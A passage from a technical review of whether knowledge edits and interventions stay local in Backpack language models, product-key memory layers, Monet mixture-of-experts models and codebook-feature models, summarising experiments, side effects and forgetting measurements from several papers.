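At the two looser limits, sense finetuning did more damage near the edit than either baseline, even though it is the method that changes the separate components. The damage was clearest in the stereotype edits, where the loss on definitions of the edited groups rose by 14% while the loss on general text was allowed to rise by at most 0.1%. An increase of 7.2 in the loss on a definition makes the whole definition about 1,300 times less probable. Few general texts mention any one of these groups, so this damage barely changes the average loss on general text.

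This is expected, because the edited senses apply wherever their word appears. A definition of "researcher" contains the word "researcher", so the model uses the edited senses, which lower the probability of the words they were trained to suppress and of any words with similar embeddings. Training may also have changed the senses too much. The loss for stereotypes is the log-probability of the unwanted word, and the loss for verb agreement is a log-ratio. Both can fall without limit, while the losses for the other four datasets cannot fall below zero. Only the two datasets with unbounded losses showed serious damage. Hewitt and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it suggests that a better training objective could remove some of the harm.

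For chief executives, the edits caused a small rise of 0.3 on the hard negatives, which concern companies that none of the edits mentioned. If the edits had changed only senses of the edited companies' names, and no hard negative shared a token with those names, the outputs on these texts would not have changed. Some of the edited senses must therefore belong to tokens that also occur in texts about other companies, such as "CEO" or a common fragment of a name. The selection rule favors tokens that are rare in general text, but a rare token is not necessarily specific to one fact.

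Pronouns are the most favourable case. The edited model passed 11.7 to 13.9 percentage points more of the test contexts, and its results did not change at any limit on the hard negatives, which are texts that have already used a pronoun for the person and then call for it again. The edit moves the senses of a word like "sheriff" towards "her", but the model can still copy the earlier pronoun through that pronoun's own senses. LoRA and full finetuning of Pythia models for the same purpose impaired their ability to repeat the right pronoun.

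At the strictest limit, damage on hard negatives is close to zero for every dataset and the average gain is still 4.8 points, so an editor who accepts modest gains can have locality on both measures. Loosening the limit from 0.001% to 0.1% raises the gain on stereotypes from 1.9 to 7.8 points, but it also causes all of the damage to the definitions.

### Lending the edit to a larger model

A Backpack of 170 million parameters is too weak to be of much use by itself. Hewitt and colleagues therefore tried to transfer its edits to GPT-J, which is 35 times larger and has no sense vectors. They run the Backpack alongside GPT-J and add the difference that the edit makes to the larger model's predictions:

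log p(new) = log p(GPT-J) + β [log p(edited Backpack) − log p(original Backpack)] + constant.

GPT-J's parameters never change. The factor β is as close to 1 as the limit on held-out loss permits. When β is 1, an edit that multiplies the odds of "Port" by 3.3 in the Backpack also multiplies them by 3.3 in GPT-J. On a text without any edited token, the original and edited Backpacks give identical predictions, so GPT-J's predictions don't change. The extra computation is little more than one run of the small model, because both versions of the Backpack use the same weights and differ only in the final sum.

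At the strictest limit, this combination improved GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points on average, while applying LoRA to GPT-J directly improved it by 1.0 and full finetuning didn't improve it. At the middle limit, LoRA gained 6.1 points and the combination 5.6. At the loosest limit, full finetuning gained 11.5, LoRA 10.8 and the combination 8.3. Damage on hard negatives followed the same pattern as in the Backpack alone, with average increases of 2.29 at the loosest limit, 0.53 at the middle and 0.00 at the strictest.

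The results differ sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. At the middle limit, LoRA improved GPT-J more than the combination did on chief executives (16.6 points against 1.0) and capitals (11.1 against 6.4), but the combination gained more on verb agreement (18.1 against 6.2). The weight on an edited sense depends entirely on how the small Backpack processes the paragraph, and GPT-J's better processing cannot correct it. This may explain the difference, since recognising that a long passage is about to name a company's chief executive is probably harder for a small model than recognising that a verb comes next.

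### Larger models and later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the sense finetuning experiments. The closest thing to a replication of any Backpack edit is the Chinese study, which shares an author with the original work and tests only the kinds of intervention used in 2023. None of these experiments used CounterFact or RippleEdits, so Backpack edits can't be compared directly with ROME or AlphaEdit. It is also unknown how well a sense edit carries over to the consequences of a fact.

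Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released a larger Backpack, with 1.4 billion parameters, in May 2023 (commit history of *levanter-backpack-1b*, 2023). According to the *Model Card for Levanter-Backpack-1.4B*, it trained for 450,000 steps on OpenWebText, the same corpus as the small model. The card reports no editing tests, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

*Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) uses Backpacks to transfer a model's abilities from one language to another by aligning the sense vectors of parallel sentences. In its last training phase, it freezes the sense vectors and their weights and keeps training the rest of the network, the reverse of sense finetuning. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents sense finetuning as a way to make localized changes without broadly disturbing the model. The held-out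 losses support that description, but the hard negatives support it only at the strictest limit and only for a model of 170 million parameters.

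## Do edits to product-key memory slots stay on target?

A Backpack applies an edited sense vector wherever its word occurs, even in passages unrelated to the edit. Product-key memory, a large table of slots, could in principle be more selective, because the model chooses slots using what it has computed from the whole text so far. For example, "Mauritius" could lead to different slots in a sentence about capitals than in one about beaches. But nobody can tell from the text alone which slots the model will read.

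No published study seems to have run a single-fact editing test such as CounterFact on a product-key model. The available evidence comes from teaching such models many facts and then measuring forgetting, and from removing knowledge of whole subjects from a related design called Monet.

### Finding the best slots among a million

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, replaced the feed-forward step in a few layers of a transformer with a lookup. Each slot has a key, which serves as its address, and a value, which is the vector it contributes. At every position in the text, a small network turns the hidden state into a query q. The layer scores each slot by the dot product of q with the slot's key, keeps the k best slots, and returns

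m = Σ wᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value of slot i. The weights wᵢ come from exponentiating the k scores and dividing by their sum. Training sets the keys, the values and the query network together.

Scoring a million keys at every position would be slow. The memory therefore stores two lists of half-keys, and each slot's key consists of one half-key from each list. The layer splits the query into halves q₁ and q₂, and the score of the slot that combines half-keys cᵢ and c′ⱼ is

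q₁·cᵢ + q₂·c′ⱼ.

Two lists of 1,000 half-keys address 1,000,000 slots, one for each pair, but the layer makes only 2,000 comparisons, each with a vector of half the length. It then takes the k best half-keys from each list and adds the scores of every pair across the two lists. With k = 32, which Lample and colleagues used, there are 1,024 sums.

This shortcut always finds the 32 best slots. If a slot's first half-key is not among the 32 best in its list, pairing each of those 32 with the slot's second half-key gives 32 slots with higher scores, so the original slot cannot be among the 32 best.

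For example, suppose k is 2 and the best scores are 5 and 4 in the first list and 3 and 2.5 in the second. The four combinations score 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5, so the layer reads the slots that score 8 and 7.5, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

Lample and colleagues run four of these lookups, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query network and half-keys, but all four share the same values. The model can therefore read up to 128 slots at each position.

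*Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the slots as a grid, in which the first half-key selects the row and the second selects the column. An editor should leave the keys alone, because changing a row's half-key changes the addresses of all 1,000 slots in that row, whereas rewriting a value changes only one slot.

### One memory for several layers

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) scaled the design up to billions of parameters. They replaced the separate slots that Lample and colleagues gave each memory layer with one pool shared by all memory layers, and found that three such layers worked best. A rewritten value can therefore enter the hidden state at three depths, even if the editor meant to change only one.

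The other change is a gate, which multiplies each entry of m by a number that depends on the hidden state x:

output = (m ⊙ silu(xᵀW₁))ᵀW₂.

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Silu is positive for positive z and slightly negative for negative z, with a minimum of about −0.28. The same change to a slot can therefore push the hidden state one way in one text and, more weakly, the opposite way in another. Backpack edits can't reverse direction like this because their weights are non-negative.

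### Three sources of side effects

If an editor rewrites one value in a product-key memory and changes nothing else, the output can change only on texts for which the model looks up that value. Edits to a Backpack are limited in the same way, but an editor can find the relevant texts by searching for the edited word. With product-key memory, the editor has to run the model and record its lookups, and the lookups on a sample of texts don't show which values the model uses on other texts.

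Unrelated texts can also share slots. If the model spread its 128 reads per token evenly over a million slots, it would read any one slot in about 1.3% of passages a hundred tokens long. With 500 edited slots, an average passage would include 6.4 reads of an edited slot, and fewer than one passage in 500 would avoid them all. Actual use is uneven, so an editor can greatly reduce this overlap by choosing slots that the model rarely reads, or increase it by choosing common ones. Each read usually contributes little to the output, since a head divides its weight among 32 slots.

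The third source is a change in later lookups. An edited value alters the hidden state from which the next memory layer computes its queries, so that layer's slot scores change even if all the keys are frozen. Suppose the layer reads the 32 highest-scoring slots, and the slot in 32nd place scored 4.10 while the one in 33rd place scored 4.05. If the edit raises the lower score by 0.06 and leaves the other unchanged, the layer reads the second slot instead of the first, though neither was edited.

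A model with only one memory layer avoids this problem on a fixed text. The layer computes its queries from the outputs of the layers below, which an edit to its values cannot affect. So the edit can change what the slots contribute, but not which slots the model reads.

The closest measurement of such internal shifts comes from a model that looks up memory rows by recent phrase instead of by learned key. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) tracked the hidden states of a 48-layer model while it learned seven tasks in turn. Training only the memory shifted the base model's hidden states two to four times less than LoRA did. The shift did not grow with the number of tasks, because successive updates largely cancelled out, but the stored tasks still interfered with one another. These results might be worse in a product-key model with several memory layers, where a shifted hidden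 state can change which rows the model reads. Phrase lookup avoids this problem because it depends only on the tokens.

### Training only the slots that a fact uses

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to reduce side effects by choosing which slots to train. For each batch of new text, they give every slot i the score

(c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) · log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)).

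Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i in the batch, B is the number of background batches (1,000 batches of general pretraining text), and bᵢ is the number of those in which the model reads slot i at least once. The formula is TF-IDF, which search engines use to find words that are typical of one document and rare in others.

A slot that the model reads in every background batch scores zero, no matter how often the model reads it for the new text, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. A slot that gets only 0.1% of the reads in the new batch but is read in just 9 background batches scores 0.001 × log(1,001/10), or 0.0046. Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots. The sense finetuning method for Backpacks similarly compares use in the example with use in general text.

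The main experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of one million slots replaced the feed-forward step in layer 12 of 22. Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 questions from the TriviaQA benchmark into statements and taught them to the model one at a time. Each training batch contained rewordings of one fact and changed up to 500 slots. They then tested the model on the TriviaQA questions and on NaturalQuestions, a separate benchmark of factual questions. Both tests use F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1.

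For about the same amount of learning, full finetuning lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 89%, LoRA by 71% and sparse memory finetuning by 11%. These are relative drops from a low starting point. The ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model seems to have started at about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions and 0.36 on the TriviaQA questions, since it has those scores at every very low learning rate. All three methods could raise the TriviaQA score above 0.7.

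Part of the gap comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the memory and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, for the baselines. They report that the memory still forgot less when every method used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, one LoRA setting reached 0.58 on TriviaQA and its NaturalQuestions score fell by 36%, to 0.09, instead of by 71%, though it also learned less. Full finetuning reached 0.65 on TriviaQA, and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01.

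A second experiment trained the models on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles that answer 100 questions. The memory method updated up to 10,000 slots per batch. It matched the baselines' best scores on those questions and again caused less forgetting.

Two variations on the method caused more forgetting. One trained every slot that the model read in a batch, with no clear gain in learning. The other chose slots only by how often the new text used them, without comparing this to background text, and the extra forgetting grew when training changed only 50 slots. Having separate slots was therefore not enough to limit the damage, and the editor also had to avoid the ones that served general purposes.

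The choice of background text mattered too. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA questions as the background, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more. The formula protects only what appears in the background sample, so if a slot matters for a topic the sample leaves out, the formula treats that slot as free to use.

### How many slots hold one fact?

The model reads partly different slots for different wordings of a fact. To find the shared ones, Lin and colleagues took the slots that the model reads for all the training statements and the test question. This core set usually has 100 to 500 slots, while a whole batch involves between 1,000 and 100,000.

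Training only part of the core set is often enough for a correct answer. Training 25 of the 477 core slots was enough for the question of how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned for tampering with a drugs test. The name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* took 25 of 169 slots, and the first US-born winner of golf's British Open took 100 of 193.

Lin and colleagues also noticed that reads from the core set often cluster at the beginnings or ends of names. This is only an impression from examples, but it suggests that learned addresses may not separate the facts about one person. If the model reads many of the same slots whenever it reaches the end of "Michelle Smith-de Bruin", new values in those slots may affect every question about her. For example, after learning that her ban lasted four years, the model might also answer "4 years" when asked how long her career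 lasted. Lin and colleagues did not test such questions.

Their forgetting tests are better evidence about damage to unrelated facts. Adding a thousand facts lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 11%, or about 0.01% per fact on average. If each edit caused broad damage, the score would have fallen further. But most of the questions are unrelated to the edited facts, so the score would barely change if edits damaged other facts about the same subject, as MEMIT's did.

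The task also differs from fact editing in what the model has to learn. The TriviaQA statements are true, and the model could answer some of the questions before training. A CounterFact edit is false, so it has to overcome whatever supports the old answer in the rest of the network. Training 25 slots may be enough to add a missing fact but not to replace one the model already knows. Cai and colleagues have tested this kind of edit, but on tables that the model looks up by phrase.

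### Repeating the experiment on a small model

A group at the University of Michigan tried sparse memory finetuning on Qwen-2.5-0.5B in two papers. Unlike the model Lin and colleagues used, Qwen was pretrained without memory layers, so the group added them and gave them some general training before teaching the model anything new.

The earlier paper, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), replaced three feed-forward layers with memories. The sparse method learned new question-answering tasks quickly, while full finetuning learned little and did worse on mathematics problems. This makes full finetuning a weak baseline, and the paper gives its results only as graphs.

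Goyal and colleagues also tried another way to rank slots, which scores a slot by

p log(p / p₀),

where p is the slot's share of reads in the new batch and p₀ is its share in background text. They call this the KL rule, because the sum of these scores over all slots is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two patterns of use. TF-IDF protected old knowledge better when the new task was TriviaQA, and the KL rule did better on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

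In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave three layers a memory of 16,384 slots each, either in place of the feed-forward step or in addition to it. They trained on 60,000 multiple-choice medical questions and measured forgetting on TriviaQA and on Wikipedia text, using perplexity for the Wikipedia text (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better).

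| Method | Medical questions (% correct) | Perplexity | TriviaQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Added memory, KL rule | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Added memory with trainable strength, KL rule | 37.8 | 13.14 | 22.3 |
| Added memory with trainable strength, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.46 | 24.5 |
| Replacement memory, KL rule | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
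| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

The sparse method forgot less than LoRA and full finetuning here too, but it also learned less. With the TF-IDF rule and a fixed memory strength, it learned almost nothing. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that their method learned as much as the alternatives. The two studies differ in model size, number of slots, optimizer and task, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

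Converting perplexity to average loss, LoRA raises the loss by about 6% and full finetuning by about 14%. Both far exceed 0.1%, the loosest limit Hewitt and colleagues allowed in their Backpack experiments, so neither baseline meets that standard for a local edit. The added memory with the KL rule has a lower loss than the original model. Its general training before the medical questions may explain this, which makes the original model a poor reference point. Comparing the model just before and just after the medical training would show the effect of the sparse updates alone, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate the two stages.

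Replacing the feed-forward steps did serious harm. Gupta and colleagues say this result agrees with a conclusion by Lin and colleagues that overwriting these steps is too destructive, but Lin and colleagues' paper does not conclude that.

Each training step in this study changed at most 512 slots per layer, about 3% of the total. But the selection changed from batch to batch over about 11,000 steps, so the finished model may differ from the original in most of its slots. Similarly, the 1,000 facts in Lin and colleagues' study could together involve up to half a million slots.

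### Removing subjects from Monet

Monet tests locality by taking knowledge out. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router decides how much each one contributes at each position. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave every layer 262,144 experts without storing that many networks. In one version of the design, the layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and forms an expert from each pair:

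Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + b′ⱼ.

The first half consists of the matrix Uᵢ and the vector bᵢ, the second of Vⱼ and b′ⱼ, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The router scores the two lists of halves separately, much as product-key lookup does, and multiplies the results to get each expert's weight. A second version divides the experts differently but shares parameters in the same way.

Park and colleagues sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into 14 subjects. They called an expert specialized in a subject if the router's probability for it was at least twice as high there as in any other subject. They then masked all the experts for one subject, omitting their contributions while the model ran, and tested the model on all 14 subjects. Masking is an intervention rather than an edit. The changes below are in percentage points for a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

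| Subject removed | Experts masked | Accuracy before (%) | Change in that subject | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 39,551 | 40.5 | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Business | 24,234 | 47.5 | −4.6 | −0.1 |
| Chemistry | 30,155 | 29.6 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| Computer science | 28,766 | 28.3 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Economics | 27,001 | 31.3 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Engineering | 24,183 | 33.8 | −4.1 | −0.1 |
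| Health | 62,398 | 38.5 | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| History | 118,407 | 39.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Law | 47,179 | 32.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics | 17,787 | 25.3 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Other | 11,045 | 37.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Philosophy | 26,863 | 37.9 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Physics | 22,594 | 31.3 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Psychology | 17,694 | 39.9 | −2.6 | −0.2 |

Masking the experts lowered scores by an average of 2.7 points on the target subject and 0.2 points on the others. The removal was selective but weak. The model averaged 35.2% before removal, and guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so masking removed only about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. In mathematics, the model had no real advantage over guessing even before removal. In engineering, it answered six fewer questions correctly out of 145.

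Averaging also hides damage to related subjects. Masking the chemistry experts lowered the biology score by 2.4 points, and masking the biology experts lowered the health score by 1.9. As with Backpack edits, the side effects were largest in subjects close to the target.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with three other models, none of which was as selective. In a dense transformer of similar size, masking specialized neurons lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points on the target subject and 1.1 on the others. For OLMoE, a mixture of experts with far fewer and larger experts than Monet, the losses were 4.9 and 2.2. No expert in OLMoE met the rule for specialization, so Park and colleagues removed the most active expert for each subject instead. Removing a whole expert may be too coarse a test. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that a single neuron inside the experts of such models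 can often identify a concept almost as well as a larger group of neurons can, which is less common in dense models. Removing selected neurons might therefore have done less damage.

The third comparison provides little evidence about locality. Park and colleagues used Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rebuild the model's internal states from a long list of features. Suppressing the features for a subject lowered accuracy in that subject by only about 0.3 points. The losses appear larger, at 4.2 points in that subject and 4.0 in the others, because they are measured against Gemma without the autoencoders, and inserting the autoencoders had already caused nearly all of the damage.

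Removing programming languages worked much better. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems where at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests.

| Language removed | Before (%) | After (%) | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
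| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

The largest side effect was a 5.3-point drop in Python after Java was removed. In the LessWrong discussion of *monet mixture of monosemantic experts for transformers*, a commenter who had tried similar removals called the exam results "slightly rushed but moderately promising" and the programming results very strong.

Without its Python experts, the model continued one Python function with shell commands and another with a C-style main function. It may still have been able to solve the problems and lost only the tendency to write in Python. A programming language is also easier for a router to separate than a subject like law, let alone a single fact, because it has distinctive words and symbols throughout.

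Park and colleagues also removed experts whose activity correlated with toxic text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, masking 4.1% of the experts lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 93% to 77%. Average benchmark performance did not change. Masking 14.4% lowered the chance to 56%, and average performance fell from 47.8% to 46.7%. One expert they identified as toxic responds to words such as "disease", "infections" and "cancers" in ordinary health advice. Removing it could affect harmless medical text, and average benchmark scores might not show the effect.

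Even a narrow expert covers much more than one fact. Park and colleagues describe one that responds to the names of US states, so masking it could affect many facts about many states. Replacing a fact would also require changing an expert's matrices, all of which it shares with other experts. In the version above, changing an expert's first half changes 511 other experts, and changing its second half changes another 511. Monet's experts therefore can't be rewritten one at a time, as the values in a product-key memory can, although they can be switched off individually.

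## Do interventions on discrete codebooks stay on target?

Masking a Monet expert removes part of the model's computation without replacing it. A codebook is a finite list of vectors, called codes, and a layer with a codebook can output only sums of these codes. This allows a finer change, because an experimenter can swap one code for another. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built language models of this kind with up to 410 million parameters.

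These swaps leave the stored codes unchanged, so they are interventions rather than edits. The experiments are good evidence about what a code controls, but much weaker evidence about whether a lasting change to it would stay local. GRACE, the best-known method that stores lasting edits in a codebook, adds the codebook to an already trained model.

### Snapping to the nearest codes

Let a be the activation vector that one part of the model is about to output, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the codes, usually 10,000 of them. The codebook compares a with every code by cosine similarity,

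sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖),

and replaces a with the plain sum of the k most similar codes:

a → Σ cᵢ, summed over the k nearest codes.

Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the codebook replaces each input with the sum of the k most similar codes. The vector (3, 1) has cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.32 and 0.82 to the three codes, so with k = 1 it becomes (1, 0). The vector (3, 1.2) also becomes (1, 0), so the difference between the two inputs is lost. With k = 2, both would become (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). One code chosen from 10,000 carries 14 bits of information and eight carry 91, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits.

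Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to a trained transformer, on every attention head, every feed-forward step, or both, and then finetuned it. A small change to an activation usually leaves the choice of code unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and the layers below would learn nothing. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the codebook had passed its input along unchanged. Among the codes, only the chosen ones receive gradients. A second loss term keeps the chosen codes close to the activations they replace, because codes are chosen by cosine similarity, which ignores length, and they otherwise tended to grow. Tamkin and colleagues summarize the drop in next-token accuracy as usually less than 5%.

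### Putting a small machine in another state

Tamkin and colleagues first tested their method on data generated by a finite-state machine, so that they knew what the codes should represent. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Each of its 100 states had ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. The training text listed the states the machine passed through, digit by digit. To predict the next digit, a model has to infer the current state from two tokens and have learned which states can follow it.

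One experiment used a four-layer transformer trained with k = 1 and codebooks on all attention heads and feed-forward steps. In the last three feed-forward layers, some codes switch on at the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in state 40, and others switch on when a particular digit follows a particular state. When a state code was active, the state machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neuron for each state, set to catch the same share of cases, was right 70.5% of the time.

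To test whether the codes cause the model's predictions, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with the code for a different state and recomputed the rest of the network. They then compared the predicted next-token probabilities with those for the new state, averaging over 500 random state transitions. Swapping the state codes in the feed-forward layers moved the predictions most of the way to those for the new state, and swapping the codes for a state plus a digit made them almost identical.

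This test is fairly strict at the position of the swap, because it compares whole probability distributions and would detect an unwanted change in any digit. It doesn't show whether the model then writes a sensible sequence from the new state. The swap also has to happen in several layers at once. Changing a single feed-forward layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so rewriting one code would leave other copies of the same information in place.

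The model in this test was also the worst of the trained models at following the machine's rules. Only 63.7% of its transitions were valid, compared with 96.8% for the same transformer without codebooks. A version with k = 128 reached 95.8%, but each code in that version is only one of 128 that are added together.

### Steering stories and encyclopedia articles

Tamkin and colleagues then studied two models of natural language, a one-layer model with 21 million parameters for children's stories and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters for Wikipedia articles. Both had codebooks only on the attention heads, with k = 8. To find codes for a topic, they listed the codes active on more than half the tokens of a passage, then picked by hand those that recurred in other passages on the same topic.

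The intervention forced these codes on at every token while the model wrote. The milder setting replaced only the least similar of the eight active codes in a head. The stronger setting filled all eight places with copies of one topic code. The table gives the share of texts that mentioned the topic, with the number of distinct topic codes in brackets.

| Model | Topic | No steering (%) | Weakest codes replaced (%) | All codes replaced (%) |
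|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 (18) | 75.0 (4) |
| Wikipedia | Football | 7.5 | 47.5 (18) | 95.0 (8) |
| Wikipedia | Movie | 27.5 | 42.5 (12) | 90.0 (5) |
| Wikipedia | Song | 20.0 | 32.5 (17) | 85.0 (11) |
| Stories | Dragon | 2.5 | 65.0 (8) | – |
| Stories | Slide | 2.5 | 95.0 (12) | – |
| Stories | Friend | 42.5 | 75.0 (9) | – |
| Stories | Flower | 0.0 | 90.0 (8) | – |
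| Stories | Fire | 2.5 | 100.0 (16) | – |
| Stories | Baby | 0.0 | 90.0 (15) | – |
| Stories | Princess | 40.0 | 87.5 (14) | – |

The stronger setting uses fewer distinct codes because a head filled with one topic code has no room for another. It still changes little of the network. Steering the larger model towards video games this way replaces 32 of the 3,072 codes active at each token across its 384 attention heads, or about 1%.

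The number of codes for a topic is a poor predictor of success. Seventeen codes for songs raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points in the Wikipedia model, while eight codes for flowers raised it by 90 in the story model. These figures are rough, because every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests only 40 texts per condition, and a text counts as a success if it contains any word from a short list. For video games, the only word on the list is "game", which could easily appear in an article about football.

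The 2023 version of *Codebook Features* doesn't measure the side effects of topic steering. It reports no fluency score, no held-out loss with the topic codes switched on, and no test of whether forcing the football codes changes facts or grammar. The samples suggest that the side effects can be large. In one, a prompt about how a war was fought continues as a description of a video game and its reviews. Tamkin and colleagues say the steered children's stories are often incoherent, though they find that the topics mostly enter grammatically. For topic steering in Backpacks, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues did report how closely the text still resembled human writing. The 2024 ICML version of *Codebook Features* adds steering of pronoun gender.

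These tests also don't measure the hardest part of locality for an edit, which is taking effect only on the intended texts. The experimenters chose when to intervene, so the interventions couldn't affect any other text. A lasting edit takes effect automatically whenever the address matches.

### Letting the codes decide when to intervene

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automated that decision. It used three already trained chat models of about eight billion parameters and left their activations continuous. For each model, it trained a separate codebook of 800 codes on the activations of one layer, building on *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025). A code counts as harmful if it appears in harmful responses more often than the average rate would predict. When a newly generated token's activation is nearest to a harmful code, TRACE rotates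 it towards the direction from that code's average activation to the average activation of the closest benign code. It leaves all other activations unchanged.

Garg and colleagues measured one side effect of TRACE, which was how often the model refused prompts it had originally answered safely. For Qwen3-8B on prompts from the WildGuard safety dataset, TRACE cut the rate of successful attacks from 87.3% to 30.6%, while the refusal rate rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. Adding a fixed "refusal direction" to the activations stopped every attack but raised the refusal rate to 96.5%. Across three models and two datasets, TRACE never changed the refusal rate by more than 1.2 percentage points.

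TRACE was less effective on Llama 3.1 8B with the same dataset. 59.2% of attacks still succeeded, no better than with a safety reminder in the prompt, although the reminder raised refusals by 4.7 points. The refusal rate could also stay stable because new refusals cancel out lost ones, and it doesn't measure changes in the content of safe answers. Garg and colleagues partly address this by setting limits on repetition, loss of likelihood, the share of altered tokens and failures on safe responses. Three of the six combinations of model and dataset met all four limits, and the other three missed one each.

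Codebooks can also help choose where to intervene. *REAL* (2025) trains a codebook on the activations of individual attention heads to find the heads most relevant to a behaviour, then steers those heads.

### When a small change vanishes and when it grows

In an ordinary transformer, almost any disturbance to one layer slightly alters everything after it, but a codebook can erase the disturbance completely. In the earlier example, moving the input from (3, 1) to (3, 1.2) did not change the output. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same effect in models that compress and rebuild images. After continuous changes, the internal values snapped back to the nearest code, and the images barely changed. The paper suggests swapping codes directly instead, as Tamkin and colleagues had done in language models.

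Close to a boundary between two codes, the codebook instead magnifies small differences. The vector (3, 1.49) becomes (1, 0), but (3, 1.51) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The inputs are 0.02 apart and the outputs are 0.89 apart, about 45 times as far. Product-key memory has a similar threshold, but a slot that drops out there had the smallest weight of those the layer read, whereas a codebook gives every chosen code full weight.

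A deliberate code swap, unlike a small disturbance, never vanishes inside a transformer, because each layer adds its output to a running hidden state that does not itself pass through a codebook. Suppose codebooks cover every attention head and feed-forward step, and an experimenter replaces code c with c̃ in one feed-forward layer. If all later codebooks select the same codes as before, the final hidden state at that position changes by exactly c̃ − c, and the states at later positions don't change. The effect would be almost as easy to predict as a Backpack edit. If a later codebook selects a different code, it adds a further difference, which may change other selections.

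This calculation is only approximate for the two natural-language models, because their feed-forward steps have no codebooks and respond to any change, however small. Tamkin and colleagues also don't report how often codebook choices flip. If a disturbance had a 0.1% chance of flipping the choice in each of the larger model's 384 codebooks, independently of the others, at least one would flip at 32% of tokens. Without measured flip rates, nobody knows whether codebooks make side effects smaller or larger on balance.

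### Rewriting a code for good

One could turn a swap into an edit by overwriting a code in the stored list. No published study seems to have done this, but the design suggests three difficulties.

The new vector would affect every input that uses the code, and the codes that Tamkin and colleagues describe are broad. One code in the Wikipedia model responds to names that start with B, including the Bahamas, the film-maker Roy Boulting and the bomber Bockscar. Rewriting its vector to correct a fact about Bockscar would disturb the other two. Other codes respond to month names, years in the 2000s or units of area. In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable. Inputs share codes even in the finite-state machine. The last feed-forward layer uses 247 codes for 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and a digit,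 so a code covers about three of these on average. Those that share a code tend to have similar next-token probabilities, so sharing doesn't harm prediction, but an edit meant for one would change all of them.

The same vector is also used both to match inputs and as the output. If an editor changes the code (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the input (3, 1.2), which used to be replaced by (1, 0), is now replaced by the edited code. The edit has changed the output for an input that never used the old code. Matching inputs against the old vector and outputting the new one would avoid this, much as product-key memory stores its keys separately from its values.

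The third difficulty is that an editor can't simply reserve a new code for a new fact. *OneRetrieval* (2026), a paper on product search in online shops, points out that learned codebooks in general assign each input to the nearest code, with no controllable way to map a particular new word to a particular code.

### GRACE, a codebook made of edits

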